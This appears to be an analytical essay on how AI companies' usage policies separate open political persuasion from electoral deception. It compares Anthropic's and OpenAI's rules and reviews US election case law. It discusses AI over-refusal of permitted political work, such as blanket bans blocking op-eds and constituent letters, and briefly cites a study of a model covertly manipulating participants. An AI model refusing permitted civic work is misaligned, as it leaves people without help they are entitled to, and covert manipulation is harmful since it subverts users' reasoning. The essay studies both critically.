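# Separating political persuasion from electoral deception in AI usage policies

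## What a usage policy has to decide about politics

A usage policy is a company's published rules on what people may use its AI models for. A company that offers an assistant, a general-purpose AI model that answers requests in conversation or carries out tasks, has to decide in those rules which political work the assistant will do. One user might ask for a fierce op-ed against a ballot measure to raise the local sales tax, with every good argument against the tax and none for it. Another might ask for a text message telling voters in a few precincts that the election is on Wednesday, when it is actually on Tuesday.

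The op-ed is ordinary politics. Readers expect an op-ed to take a side, supporters of the tax can answer it the next day, and anyone who finds the argument weak can ignore it and vote yes. The text message makes no argument. A voter who believes it arrives a day late and can't vote, though her opinion of the tax hasn't changed, and by then a correction is useless. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes tricks, which get people to pick one option over another, from traps, which remove options. The false date has something of both, since it is a lie that keeps people from voting.

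Most political requests are harder to place than these two, and campaigns now use AI heavily. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a Nieman Lab summary of a story published by the journalism institute Poynter. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune, reports an earlier tally by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. By October 11, the group had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it.

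That 70% is probably too low. The group finds AI ads by following news coverage, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). A labelled ad is easy to catch that way, while an unlabelled one has to look wrong to somebody. On the other hand, a missing label is a long way from a lie. Some of these ads used AI where an older ad would have used stock footage of a handshake. Nor do the sums measure harm: Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR after the election that the ads had not moved voters. James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Texas Senate race, was among the candidates whom opponents deepfaked most, a deepfake being AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing what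 they did not. (One victory can't show how many votes the deepfakes cost him.)

### Four faults a political message can have

Persuasion, manipulation and deception overlap in everyday speech, and researchers' definitions of them don't always suit a usage policy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. It defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and deception as manipulation that plants a false belief. These definitions work for an experiment, but in a usage policy they would put an op-ed and a false election date under the same heading, so a narrower term is more useful. Here, political persuasion means open advocacy for or against a candidate, party, ballot measure or policy,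 however one-sided. Electoral deception means misleading voters about how to vote, about facts or recordings, or about who is speaking, in order to affect an election.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition of deceiving: intentionally causing a belief that one knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, an attempt that fools nobody isn't deception. A usage policy has to cover attempts too, because an assistant must respond before any voter has read the message. The entry also points out that people can deceive without saying anything false. For example, a text could truthfully say that the polling station at the library has closed, but leave out that its replacement opened across the street.

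The first thing to check in a message is its content, including what it leads readers to conclude. A false polling date fails this check, and so does the text about the library.

A video can be fake even when the words in it are real. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico read aloud posts from his X account. He had written the posts, as PolitiFact (2026) noted, but the clips of him reading them were fabricated. A later ad from his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that he never gave, so both the words and the footage were invented. The March ad would be allowed under a rule based only on whether the words are true, while a ban on all AI-made video would block both ads and also the handshake.

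A message can also be accurate and use genuine evidence, yet mislead people about where it comes from. For example, a consultant might write three hundred letters to a city council, each with correct traffic figures and a different invented name. The letters would give councillors a false idea of how many residents care about traffic, and that may decide their vote. Passing off organised or automated messages as the independent views of many people is usually called astroturfing.

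The remaining fault is a method that works by getting past the reader's judgment, and this fault is much harder to write into a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main definitions of manipulation. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses reason. Read literally, that definition misses guilt trips and nagging, which the target notices, but a looser reading condemns a graphic warning about texting while driving. Others define manipulation as trickery, which doesn't easily cover peer pressure, or as pressure, which covers peer pressure but not misdirection.

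These definitions would be little help to somebody reviewing a draft speech, as political examples show. Noggle discusses the Daisy ad of 1964, in which a small child counts flower petals just before a nuclear explosion and a voiceover hints that Barry Goldwater might start a nuclear war. Writers often cite it as a model of manipulation, though its appeal to fear was hardly deceptive and its purpose was obvious. Churchill's wartime speeches also appealed to emotion, but it would be odd to call them manipulative. Noggle's survey includes a test by the political theorist Keith Dowding that might distinguish the ad from the speeches. It requires persuaders to offer only reasons that move them too, express only emotions they really feel, and seek the truth or an agreement together with the listener. Hardly any campaign would pass that test. A hired speechwriter would routinely fail it, and it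 is unclear how it would apply to an op-ed drafted by an AI assistant.

Experiments have not identified a simpler marker. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, in which a model argued for one side of a question on public policy, finance or health. They counted the manipulative cues in the model's writing and measured how far people's beliefs and actions shifted. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict whether people were moved, so counting suspect phrases is a poor way to judge effect. The researchers still treat an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a wrong in itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats distinguishing harmful manipulation from legitimate influence as a difficulty in its own right.

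A policy can therefore regulate content, evidence and source more reliably than method, because a reviewer can at least sometimes check each of those three against a fact. It can still prohibit particular methods, such as threats, but a general ban on "manipulative" political writing would leave each reviewer to decide whether something like the Daisy ad was fair.

### The user's persuasion and the assistant's own

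All of this concerns messages that a user wants to send to other people. An assistant can also influence the user, and a policy may need to judge the same text differently in that case. The user who requested the op-ed chose the side, knows that the draft leaves out the other one, and will take responsibility for it under her own name. If she had instead asked what the ballot measure would do, and the assistant had presented the op-ed's arguments as a neutral summary, she would have received advocacy that she didn't ask for and might have had no way of noticing.

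Companies make this distinction too. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it designs its models not to manipulate users or hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them in a particular direction. That is a standard for the assistant's own voice. It would make no sense for the op-ed, because the user asked for the other side to be left out. In the DeepMind experiments, the model had a covert goal and talked directly with participants, so the results are mainly evidence about the assistant's own voice and much weaker evidence about whether drafting a one-sided leaflet does any harm.

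Persuasion and deception are hard to separate when a campaign deploys an assistant to chat with voters. The campaign is the customer and chooses the message, but voters may take the assistant for a neutral source. Policy writers have to decide whether the campaign's expectations or the voters' should count.

### Legislatures, courts and companies

Legislatures pass statutes on AI in elections, courts decide which of them survive, and companies write the usage policies. In the US, the legislating has mostly been done by the states. According to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 28 states have laws on AI in political ads, most of which require disclosure rather than impose a ban, and there is essentially no federal regulation. Enforcement is only starting. Oregon's Secretary of State has been investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican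 congressional primary in May 2026, broke the state's two-year-old disclosure law with a flurry of videos, in what the public broadcaster OPB (2026) calls a test case.

The First Amendment restricts government, not private companies. Its text says "Congress shall make no law", and the Supreme Court has long applied its speech clause to the states as well. In Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019), the Court held that it did not bind a private nonprofit running public-access television channels, even though New York City had chosen the nonprofit to run them. Moody v. NetChoice (2024) treated a social-media company's choices about what to show in its feeds as expression that the Amendment protects from the state. Neither case concerned AI assistants, but a private company refusing a request on its own initiative looks much more like the nonprofit than the city. A refusal forced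 by an official would be different, because the Court said in NRA v. Vullo (2024) that government may not coerce private firms into suppressing speech on its behalf.

A company can therefore adopt rules that a state could not. In its policy for the 2024 election, Anthropic (2024) barred users from using its Claude models to promote any "specific candidate, party or issue". Courts would soon strike down a statute that imposed the same ban on citizens. But a company is free only to be stricter than the law, because its usage policy can't waive a valid law that applies to it.

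Election case law is useful to a company writing a usage policy because judges have spent decades finding out which election rules people can apply consistently, and a company that ignores it will have to repeat that work. Minnesota used to forbid voters to wear "political" insignia at the polls. In Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky (2018), the Supreme Court struck the rule down because nobody could reliably say what the word covered. At the hearing, the state's lawyer said that a shirt printed with the Second Amendment could be banned but one printed with the First could not. The Court added that it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A usage policy that forbids "political content" has the same problem as Minnesota's rule, and its reviewers have far less time than a poll worker to judge each case.

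Ohio's former ban on false statements about candidates shows how such rules can be abused. Anyone could file a complaint. In 2010 Steven Driehaus, a congressman, complained about a planned billboard accusing him of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. The billboard's owner backed out after Driehaus's lawyer threatened legal action. Driehaus then lost the election and dropped the complaint, so the state never reached a final decision on whether the claim was false. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2016 under strict scrutiny, which requires a law restricting speech by its content to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A company doesn't have to pass that test, but it could still repeat Ohio's problem, for instance by suspending accounts in the last week before a vote because rival campaigns complained.

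Rules that make an advertiser say who paid have fared better. The Court upheld them for broadcast ads in Citizens United v. FEC (2010), although in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995) it had protected a woman handing out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. The rough pattern is that the rules that lasted depended on facts a record can settle, such as an election date or a payer's name, while the ones that failed made an official judge what was political or what was true in a live campaign. It is only rough because the judges were also worried about fines and prosecutions, which an assistant's refusal does not carry.

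### Over-refusal and under-refusal

Wherever the company draws the line, the assistant will sometimes make mistakes in applying it. Over-refusal is declining a request that the policy permits, or ought to permit, such as refusing to help with the op-ed because the request mentions an election. Under-refusal is helping with a request that the policy forbids, such as the one for the false date, perhaps because the user described it as a routine reminder. The stated aim of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is to balance enabling beneficial uses against mitigating potential harms. Unless a company gets better at telling good requests from bad ones, reducing one kind of error means accepting more of the other.

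Over-refusals and under-refusals harm different people. A well-funded campaign that meets a refusal can pay a copywriter, but a retired teacher organising against the sales tax may have nobody else to ask. If her op-ed doesn't get written, the company is unlikely to hear about it. Under-refusals are easier to see afterwards, because a journalist can trace a hoax text back to the assistant that drafted it, so a company that reacts to bad publicity will tend to refuse too much. There is also some pressure the other way. Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss certain political topics as a fault in their tests for political bias, though he doubts that a refusal is in itself a sign of bias.

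How much legitimate speech a strict rule blocks depends on what it prohibits. A rule against telling voters the wrong election date would block little of it, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to do that, apart from people such as election officials preparing a warning about the hoax. A strict rule against false claims about a candidate's record would catch a great deal of ordinary campaigning, because the two sides disagree about what the record is.

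The words "or ought to permit" in the definition of over-refusal also matter. Under a literal reading of Anthropic's 2024 rule, an assistant that declined to write the op-ed would have been applying the policy correctly, so the retired teacher's complaint would be with the policy.

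## Choosing how much political work to allow

The teacher's complaint is about how much honest political work a company will let its assistant do. Companies have taken three approaches. Some forbid all campaigning. OpenAI forbids what it calls scaled campaign messaging, which is campaign content that someone produces, adapts or sends in bulk. Anthropic used to forbid campaigning, but since November 2026 it has forbidden only deception and disruption, such as interfering with a vote count. All three approaches rule out the text message with the wrong election date, but they differ in how much honest campaigning they forbid.

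Critics of a total ban usually understate its advantages. A company that turns down every campaign speech doesn't have to work out which ones are accurate, and nobody can accuse it of writing better speeches for one party. A ban is also cautious while nobody knows how AI will affect elections, because a company can lift it later but can't take back campaign letters that voters have already read.

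The argument for limiting scale is that AI makes it practical to write to voters individually in large numbers. People could always write op-eds, but writing a different letter to each of 50,000 voters used to take more staff than most campaigns could hire. A scale rule stops the mass letters while still letting a teacher get help with one op-ed. It may also be easier to apply than a rule about truth, since a company can see in its own records that an account has produced thousands of drafts, but can't use those records to check a claim about how a senator voted.

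The third option rests on the idea that only deception and disruption wrong the voter. A voter who gets an honest letter that is openly from a campaign can consider it or throw it away. It isn't obvious why she should mind that an AI drafted it, or that 50,000 other people got one.

### What Anthropic's ban caught

Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on June 6, 2024 barred promoting any political candidate, party, issue or "position", as well as soliciting votes or donations. Another clause barred lobbying, including attempts to influence legislators on policy. Read literally, that clause covers a parent who wants help with a letter to her state representative about school buses.

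The words "issue or position" probably caused most of the ban's problems. There are few candidates and parties, but almost anything can be a political issue, and a policy paper usually ends by recommending something. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) reports that users complained that the blanket ban limited policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic gave no numbers, so we know what kinds of work the ban limited but not how much work it affected.

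For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only 0.51% were about elections or voting. An assistant applying a rule about political "issues" therefore has to assess about eleven times as many conversations as one applying a rule about elections. Most of these may involve no advocacy, since they include people following the news or looking up government services, but the assistant still has to distinguish them from the ones that do.

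Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, or roughly one for every 2,900 political conversations. Suppose a company's broad ban wrongly stopped one political conversation in a hundred. Even if the ban caught every harmful conversation, it would block about 29 legitimate conversations for each harmful one.

That 0.002% is imprecise, though. It comes to about five conversations in a sample of 250,000, so another week might give a rate several times higher or lower. It is also weak evidence about organised campaigns, since a firm sending political messages in bulk would more likely connect its own software to the model through Anthropic's developer interface than type into the consumer app.

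It is also unclear how well the 2024 ban worked. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes automated detection with human audits, changes to the prompts on claude.ai, checks on developers' uses and, "in some extreme cases", account suspensions, but it doesn't report how many campaign requests these measures stopped. Such a ban may be impossible to enforce evenly, because an op-ed against a sales tax looks much like a student's persuasive essay on the same tax. Campaign volunteers can get a draft by not mentioning their role, so the ban mostly stops those who are open about it.

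### From banning campaigns to banning deception

When Anthropic dropped the ban, it said the ban had been appropriate given the "unknown risks" of AI-generated content, and that it still took those risks seriously. The replacement, which took effect on September 15, 2025, restricted deceptive or disruptive uses, as well as voter and campaign targeting. Anthropic summed up the forbidden activity as "misleading or invasive".

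"Invasive" presumably referred to the targeting. The 2025 version barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". This banned microtargeting, which is using data about individuals or narrow groups to choose or rewrite political messages for them. If a database listed a voter as a nurse, a campaign couldn't use that information to have Claude write her a letter about hospital funding, even if the letter was accurate.

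Anthropic has since removed that clause. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, traces the removal to the version that took effect on November 12, 2026. The policy's version history shows no versions between that one and the version of September 2025, so the clause lasted just under fourteen months. It was still in force for the midterms, which took place nine days before Anthropic's permission for personalised targeting took effect. Anthropic also removed a ban on "systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity" and the reference to targeted campaign activities in the section's title.

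Anthropic gave a much vaguer reason for the deletion than for the 2025 change. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the year's edits as clarifications of existing rules. It presents the political changes, under the heading "Refocusing our elections section", as the latest in a series of refinements. But removing a prohibition is more than a clarification, and "refocusing" doesn't explain why targeting that was invasive in 2025 is acceptable now. One plausible reading is that Anthropic came to see deception as the real problem. In the same revision, it gathered its rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into a new section that covers both commercial and political deception.

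Anthropic's current policy still limits some targeting. Users may not break privacy law or infer people's political opinions from biometric data. A ban on secretly building profiles of individuals for sale applies only if the profiles serve a use that the policy forbids elsewhere. Since the policy no longer forbids honest targeting, that ban does not seem to cover a consultant who combines a lawful voter file with shopping data and sells the result to a campaign. Another clause bars scoring people on their "social behavior" without their knowledge or consent. Campaigns routinely score voters on how likely they are to vote, and it is unclear whether voting counts as social behavior.

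Anthropic loosened its rules on campaigning but made it easier for itself to act against users. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to reserve the right to suspend an account if it learned of a violation, and now it only has to suspect one. It also added warnings and usage limits as milder responses. A campaign that loses access over a mistaken suspicion in the last week before a vote could be worse off than if the rules had always been strict, because it could have planned to work without the assistant.

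Judging what is deceptive is the harder problem with a deception-only policy. Anthropic bars "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", and its list of subjects includes candidates, parties and policies. If the teacher's op-ed correctly gives the sales tax's average cost per household but leaves out that groceries are exempt, one reviewer might call it misleading, while another might see the omission as normal for an op-ed.

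Broader bans also raise this question, but less often. The 2024 version prohibited false information about candidates too, but an assistant following it would have refused the op-ed without checking the figures. Once a company permits advocacy, reviewers who read "misleading" strictly bring back much of the old ban, while those who read it loosely stop little besides outright fabrication.

### OpenAI's limit on scale

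In OpenAI's help-centre article *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, political campaigning covers generating or distributing scaled campaign messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The messaging can be written, audio or visual, and the advocacy can be direct or implied. The restrictions apply to every user, including individual supporters and official campaigns.

Campaigns may also use the assistant to prepare staff memos, plan events, summarise polls and public records, write code, handle compliance, and analyse data for budgets or trends. They can get help with speeches, scripts, talking points and slogan ideas, as long as a person will deliver them. Most of this work either stays inside the campaign or reaches the public through a person speaking.

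Users may not use the assistant to create campaign messages at scale, automate outreach, decide which people should receive which message, run a public-facing campaign chatbot, or connect campaign content to outside distribution tools. The rule on choosing recipients covers audiences as well as individual voters. A campaign can therefore ask for a summary of a poll that shows renters turning against the sales tax, but it can't ask whether renters should get the leaflet about rent, even though it may well be able to work that out from the summary.

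OpenAI gives no number for "scaled". Its examples of prohibited content include campaign emails, texts, posts and comments, without mentioning quantity. On their own, these examples would forbid drafting a single Facebook post for a school-board candidate, but the definition presumably limits them to bulk production. Audience size can't be the test, because OpenAI allows speeches, and a televised speech can reach millions of people.

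The article advises campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messaging, or that automates sending it. This test clearly covers a program that writes and sends 50,000 letters. It is less helpful to a volunteer who wants three versions of a flyer, one each for renters, homeowners and shopkeepers. Her flyers are segmented, but there are only three. Translation is also hard to classify. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists it as a permitted task, yet translating one flyer into six languages for six neighbourhoods also adapts a campaign message for different groups.

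A company that wants a scale rule would do better to base it on things it can observe, such as how many versions of one message an account has requested and whether software sends them without a person deciding to. The rule would still miss some cases, such as a campaign that asks for one letter with blanks for the voter's name, street and main concern, then uses its own mailing software to fill them in.

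OpenAI forbids individualised or segmented campaign messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". It doesn't explain why, but the rule makes sense if the concern is volume rather than error. A reviewer can catch a wrong date or an insult, but she can read forty tailored appeals in far less time than it would take to write them, so her review does little to limit how much a campaign sends. Human review makes more sense as a safeguard where the danger is a wrong answer. Anthropic, for instance, requires it before anyone relies on Claude's recommendations about medical treatment or credit.

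OpenAI says it limits campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Its election statement similarly ties the ban to a period when people are still working out norms for AI in politics. This is an argument for delaying campaign uses, but it doesn't imply that anything is wrong with honest mass persuasion, and it should weaken as people get used to AI.

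Yet OpenAI has set no date or condition for lifting the ban. On October 20, 2026, it renewed the ban and specified that it covers images and video. By contrast, it limited its promise not to run political ads on its own platform to "this cycle". NPR reported after the midterms that AI-generated ads hadn't moved voters. This is some evidence that the danger is smaller than people feared, although an ad that everyone sees is a poor guide to what thousands of tailored letters might do. A company that adopts OpenAI's reason for the ban should also set a date for reviewing the rule and decide beforehand what evidence would lead it to drop it.

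### The blunter rule behind the article

The help article interprets a much stricter formal policy, which OpenAI restates there as prohibiting use for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilisation means trying to stop people voting. In June 2026 Bernard noticed that OpenAI's election statement didn't match a formal ban on "any use" for political campaigning. In the statement, OpenAI objected only to scaled messaging and was open to other campaign work.

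The article narrows this gap by giving "political campaigning" an unusual meaning. Writing a candidate's stump speech is campaigning in ordinary English, but not under OpenAI's definition, because nobody is producing it at scale. But a speechwriter who reads only the formal policy will conclude that OpenAI forbids her work and won't ask, and a reviewer who reads only that policy might suspend her.

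OpenAI's article also leaves "lobbying" undefined. The retired teacher can probably get help with an op-ed against the ballot measure, since it is a single piece under her own name. If she writes to her state senator about the same tax, she may be lobbying, and the article doesn't specify whether a single letter from a constituent counts. It would be odd if the private letter were more likely to break the rules than the newspaper column. OpenAI could fix most of this by moving its definition of campaigning into the formal policy and adding one for lobbying.

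The table shows how Anthropic's 2024 ban, OpenAI's help article and Anthropic's current text would treat several requests. It assumes that everything in the requests is accurate except the election date in the last row.

| Request | Anthropic, June 2024 | OpenAI's help article | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed op-ed against a ballot measure | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
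| A constituent's letter to a legislator about a bill | Forbidden as lobbying | Unclear | Allowed |
| Forty versions of a fundraising email for forty donor groups, all checked by staff | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A campaign chatbot that tells voters it is an AI | Forbidden if it promotes the candidate | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A text giving voters the wrong election date | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

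The two current policies differ on the emails and the chatbot. Both uses are honest, and both would let a campaign reach far more people individually than its staff could alone. Whether a company should forbid them depends mostly on how a large amount of honest persuasion affects voters.

### What other companies forbid

Other large developers have published less about political uses of their assistants. Bernard compared their positions in June 2026, with these results:

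| Company | Position in June 2026 | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Rules against deception in search and advertising, and against election misinformation on YouTube; its elections page did not discuss specific rules against making deceptive content with Gemini | Deception only, mainly where content is distributed |
| Meta | Llama's terms prohibited creating or promoting disinformation; its elections statement had nothing on safeguards for Meta AI or Llama | Deception only |
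| Perplexity | Prohibited use for political campaigns | Total ban |
| Mistral | Had election-specific policies and some guardrails | Not clear from the comparison |
| xAI | No clear elections policy; its assistant reportedly endorsed candidates | None |

Google and Meta have less need to stop every deceptive request at the drafting stage because they also run platforms where people would post the results. Google can remove a misleading video from YouTube no matter which company's model produced it. Anthropic has no comparable platform and has little chance of seeing where a leaflet goes once a user copies it out of Claude. A company in that position would be making a mistake if it copied Google's emphasis on policing distribution.

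A strict policy can also achieve less because other companies have different rules. A campaign that OpenAI turns away can try a company with looser rules, or run a model such as Llama on its own computers, where Meta can't monitor how it is used. This matters more for a total ban on campaigning than for a ban on deception. The total ban's benefit to voters depends on campaigns not finding another supplier, while a company has good reason to refuse to write a hoax even if somebody else will.

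## Forbidding falsehoods about how, when and where to vote

A voting-procedure falsehood is a false statement about when, where or how to vote, or who may vote. It is the easiest kind of hoax to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about fundraising emails and campaign chatbots, but both forbid text messages that give the wrong election date. US law is also firmer on these falsehoods than on other false election speech, though less firm than people often assume. The best-known prosecution for lying about how to vote failed in 2025, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court ordered Minnesota to stop enforcing part of its ban on such lies, though only against one group.

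### What states may forbid

The usual starting point is a footnote in Mansky, the 2018 Supreme Court case about political insignia. In it, the Court said that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. The footnote concerned buttons reading "Please I.D. Me", which some voters had wanted to wear although Minnesota did not require photo ID. The state argued that the buttons would confuse other voters about what they had to bring.

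The Court did not have to decide how far that power goes, and the case concerned polling places, where government has more power over speech than on a street or a website. Still, many lawyers who dislike bans on political lies accept this one. Volokh (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Eugene Volokh in Support of Defendant-Appellant*, argues that the First Amendment probably permits a narrow ban on knowing lies about the mechanics of voting. A court can easily check when the polls close, so prosecutors have little room to target their opponents over ambiguous statements. A voter who believes the lie suffers a specific harm, and officials and reporters may not have time to correct it in the last days before an election.

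Several states have such bans. The table breaks three of them into their elements.

| Element | Minnesota 204C.035 (the older law) | Virginia 24.2-1005.1 | Minnesota 211B.075 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | Deceiving another person | False information | "Materially false" information |
| Subject | Time, place or manner of the election; who may vote | Date, time and place of the election; some details of a voter's registration and polling place | Open-ended; examples include time, place, manner, eligibility and threats to safety |
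| Knowledge | The speaker knows | The speaker knows | The speaker knows |
| Intent | To prevent someone from voting | To impede a voter | To impede or prevent someone from voting |
| Time window | None | None | Within 60 days of an election |

These laws require both knowledge and intent. A volunteer who texts her neighbours the address of last year's polling place, believing it is current, lacks the knowledge. Someone who posts a false date purely to annoy a rival campaign knows the date is wrong but may not intend to keep anyone from voting. Neither would be guilty, although either message could prevent someone from voting.

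Virginia's list of subjects is closed, which gives speakers fair warning but leaves gaps. A message claiming that police will arrest people with unpaid fines at the polls may contain no error about the date, time or place. Minnesota's newer law would cover that message, but its open-ended list also covers claims that are much harder to check than a date.

### The 2026 ruling against Minnesota

One of those harder claims reached the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. In 2023 the state restored the vote to more than 50,000 people with felony convictions, according to Democracy Docket's *Minnesota Law Prohibiting Election Disinformation and Voter Intimidation Upheld by Federal Judge*. They can now vote as long as they aren't in prison. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, which had won Mansky, believes the state constitution requires people to finish their whole sentence first, including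 any supervised release. It wanted to keep telling the public that felons still serving their sentences have no right to vote.

Anoka County, one of the defendants, called this a verifiably false statement of Minnesota law and an effort to deter eligible citizens from voting. A district judge ruled against the Alliance, partly because, as the state's *Ellison Brief* describes it, a group that believes its own claim isn't knowingly lying and so isn't covered by the statute. That would normally reassure a speaker, but the county had already filed a counterclaim asking for damages and an order to stop.

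In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Stras (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that reversed the judge's refusal to protect the Alliance while the case continues. He read the *Mansky* footnote as allowing a state to ban misleading messages about voting only when the ban otherwise satisfies the First Amendment. He found no historical tradition of treating lies about voting as unprotected speech, and noted that the Supreme Court had protected even lies about military medals in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). He therefore applied strict scrutiny, which Minnesota's law failed.

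The law failed because it was both too broad and too narrow. It restricted more speech than it needed to, because Minnesota has the names and contact details of everyone on supervised release and could tell them directly that they may vote. It also let anyone who claimed an injury sue the speaker, which encourages people to sue their political opponents. Yet it did not cover lies that tell ineligible people they can vote. As Stras pointed out, the Alliance could have run an ad telling 16-year-olds that they can vote.

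The order protects only the Alliance and its members, and the court was making a preliminary estimate of who would win. But if strict scrutiny applies to every false statement about voting, then a person who sends out the wrong election date can invoke it too. A state would have a much stronger argument in that case, because it couldn't contact everyone who might have seen a hoax the night before the election, and people don't sincerely disagree about the Constitution when they give the wrong date. A narrow ban on false dates and places would therefore probably survive, although this ruling doesn't settle the question. A ban on false statements about eligibility would be harder to defend, because people can honestly disagree about what the law on eligibility is.

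### The text-to-vote memes

Douglass Mackey ran a pro-Trump Twitter account under the name Ricky Vaughn, which had about 51,000 followers by September 2016. On November 1, a week before the presidential election, he posted an image that looked like an ad from the Clinton campaign. It read "Avoid the line. Vote from home" and told people to text "Hillary" to 59925. Shortly after midnight he posted a similar image in Spanish, and that day he reposted one from another user.

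No state accepts votes by text. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Mackey* (2025), about 5,000 people texted the number. The Clinton campaign had already noticed similar images online, and the company that controlled the number had set up an automatic reply saying the ad was not connected with the campaign. About 98% of those who texted received it. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting properly.

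A user reported the first image within an hour, and Twitter initially decided that it broke no rules. The company reversed its decision and suspended the account only after news organisations covered the story.

The Justice Department charged Mackey in January 2021. It had no federal statute specifically against lies about voting, so it used section 241 of the federal criminal code, a law Congress passed in 1870 against the Ku Klux Klan. Section 241 makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" anyone in the exercise of a federal right. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Mackey had conspired with someone else.

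Prosecutors relied mostly on evidence from private Twitter groups, above all one called the War Room. In late October its members had discussed how to spread such images without fooling Trump supporters into staying home. One suggested making the offer more believable by calling it unfair that only Clinton supporters could vote by text. A member known as Microchip pleaded guilty and testified that the group had "kind of like a silent agreement". Mackey testified that he had muted the War Room, found the images on the message board 4chan, and posted them to rile the media and the Clinton campaign. The jurors told the judge they could not agree. She asked them to keep trying, and on March 31, 2023 they convicted him. He received a seven-month prison sentence.

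The Second Circuit reversed the conviction on July 9, 2025 and ordered an acquittal. The War Room received more than 600 messages a day, but only 12 in total concerned voting by text or tweet. Members had posted them in two short bursts, and Mackey hadn't written anything in the group for two weeks. His images also did not follow the group's advice to make clear that only Clinton supporters could vote this way. Prosecutors had not shown that he saw the plan, let alone joined it, and both sides accepted that a person acting alone does not violate section 241 by posting such images.

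The judges assumed, without deciding, that section 241 covers a conspiracy to deceive voters. They also didn't decide whether the First Amendment would allow the law to be used that way. The reversal therefore doesn't establish a right to tell people falsely that they can vote by text.

Two law professors had filed opposing briefs on that question. Richard Hasen, an election-law scholar, argued that a person who tricks a voter out of voting does "injure" her. He traced this idea through three centuries of cases, starting in England in 1703, according to *Mackey amicus brief* (2024), a summary by Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that helped write his brief. He read section 241 as punishing "purposeful lies about when, where, or how people vote", a phrase quoted in the Yale Daily News' *Law School clinic files brief to combat intentionally false statements about voting*, and argued that the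 law isn't too broad.

In a brief filed a month earlier, Volokh argued that nothing in the statute limits it to lies. The trial court had read "injure" to include anything that hinders voting or makes it more difficult. By that standard, he argued, a campaign could commit a crime by publicising a lopsided poll, since research suggests such polls lower turnout. He also quoted the Justice Department's 2017 manual, which said that no federal criminal law directly prohibited giving the public false information about the date of an election. Members of Congress had introduced narrower bills in 2005, 2007 and 2021, but none became law.

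Hasen makes a good historical case that losing a vote is an injury. Volokh's point about warning is harder to answer, because a citizen can hardly know that an 1870 law forbids something if, according to the federal prosecutors' manual, no law directly does. But the two disagree much less about what a well-written rule could forbid. A company can publish a narrow rule and apply it from that day on, so it doesn't have to stretch an old statute to cover a meme.

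### Two robocalls

A rule that covers only dates and places, however, can be too narrow. In August 2020 two conservative operatives, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, arranged about 85,000 robocalls, including thousands to the Detroit area. The recording falsely warned that if people voted by mail, the police would use their details to pursue old warrants and credit-card companies would use them to collect debts. Such a rule would not cover these claims, because they were about the consequences of voting by mail rather than when or where to vote.

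Civil-rights plaintiffs sued Wohl and Burkman in federal court in New York, and the state's attorney general joined the suit. Protect Democracy (2022) filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs' request for a ruling without a trial. In March 2023 the judge held Wohl and Burkman liable under the Voting Rights Act and a Klan-era civil law, which both forbid intimidating voters. The two men settled in 2024 for up to $1.25 million. They had also pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in Ohio in 2022.

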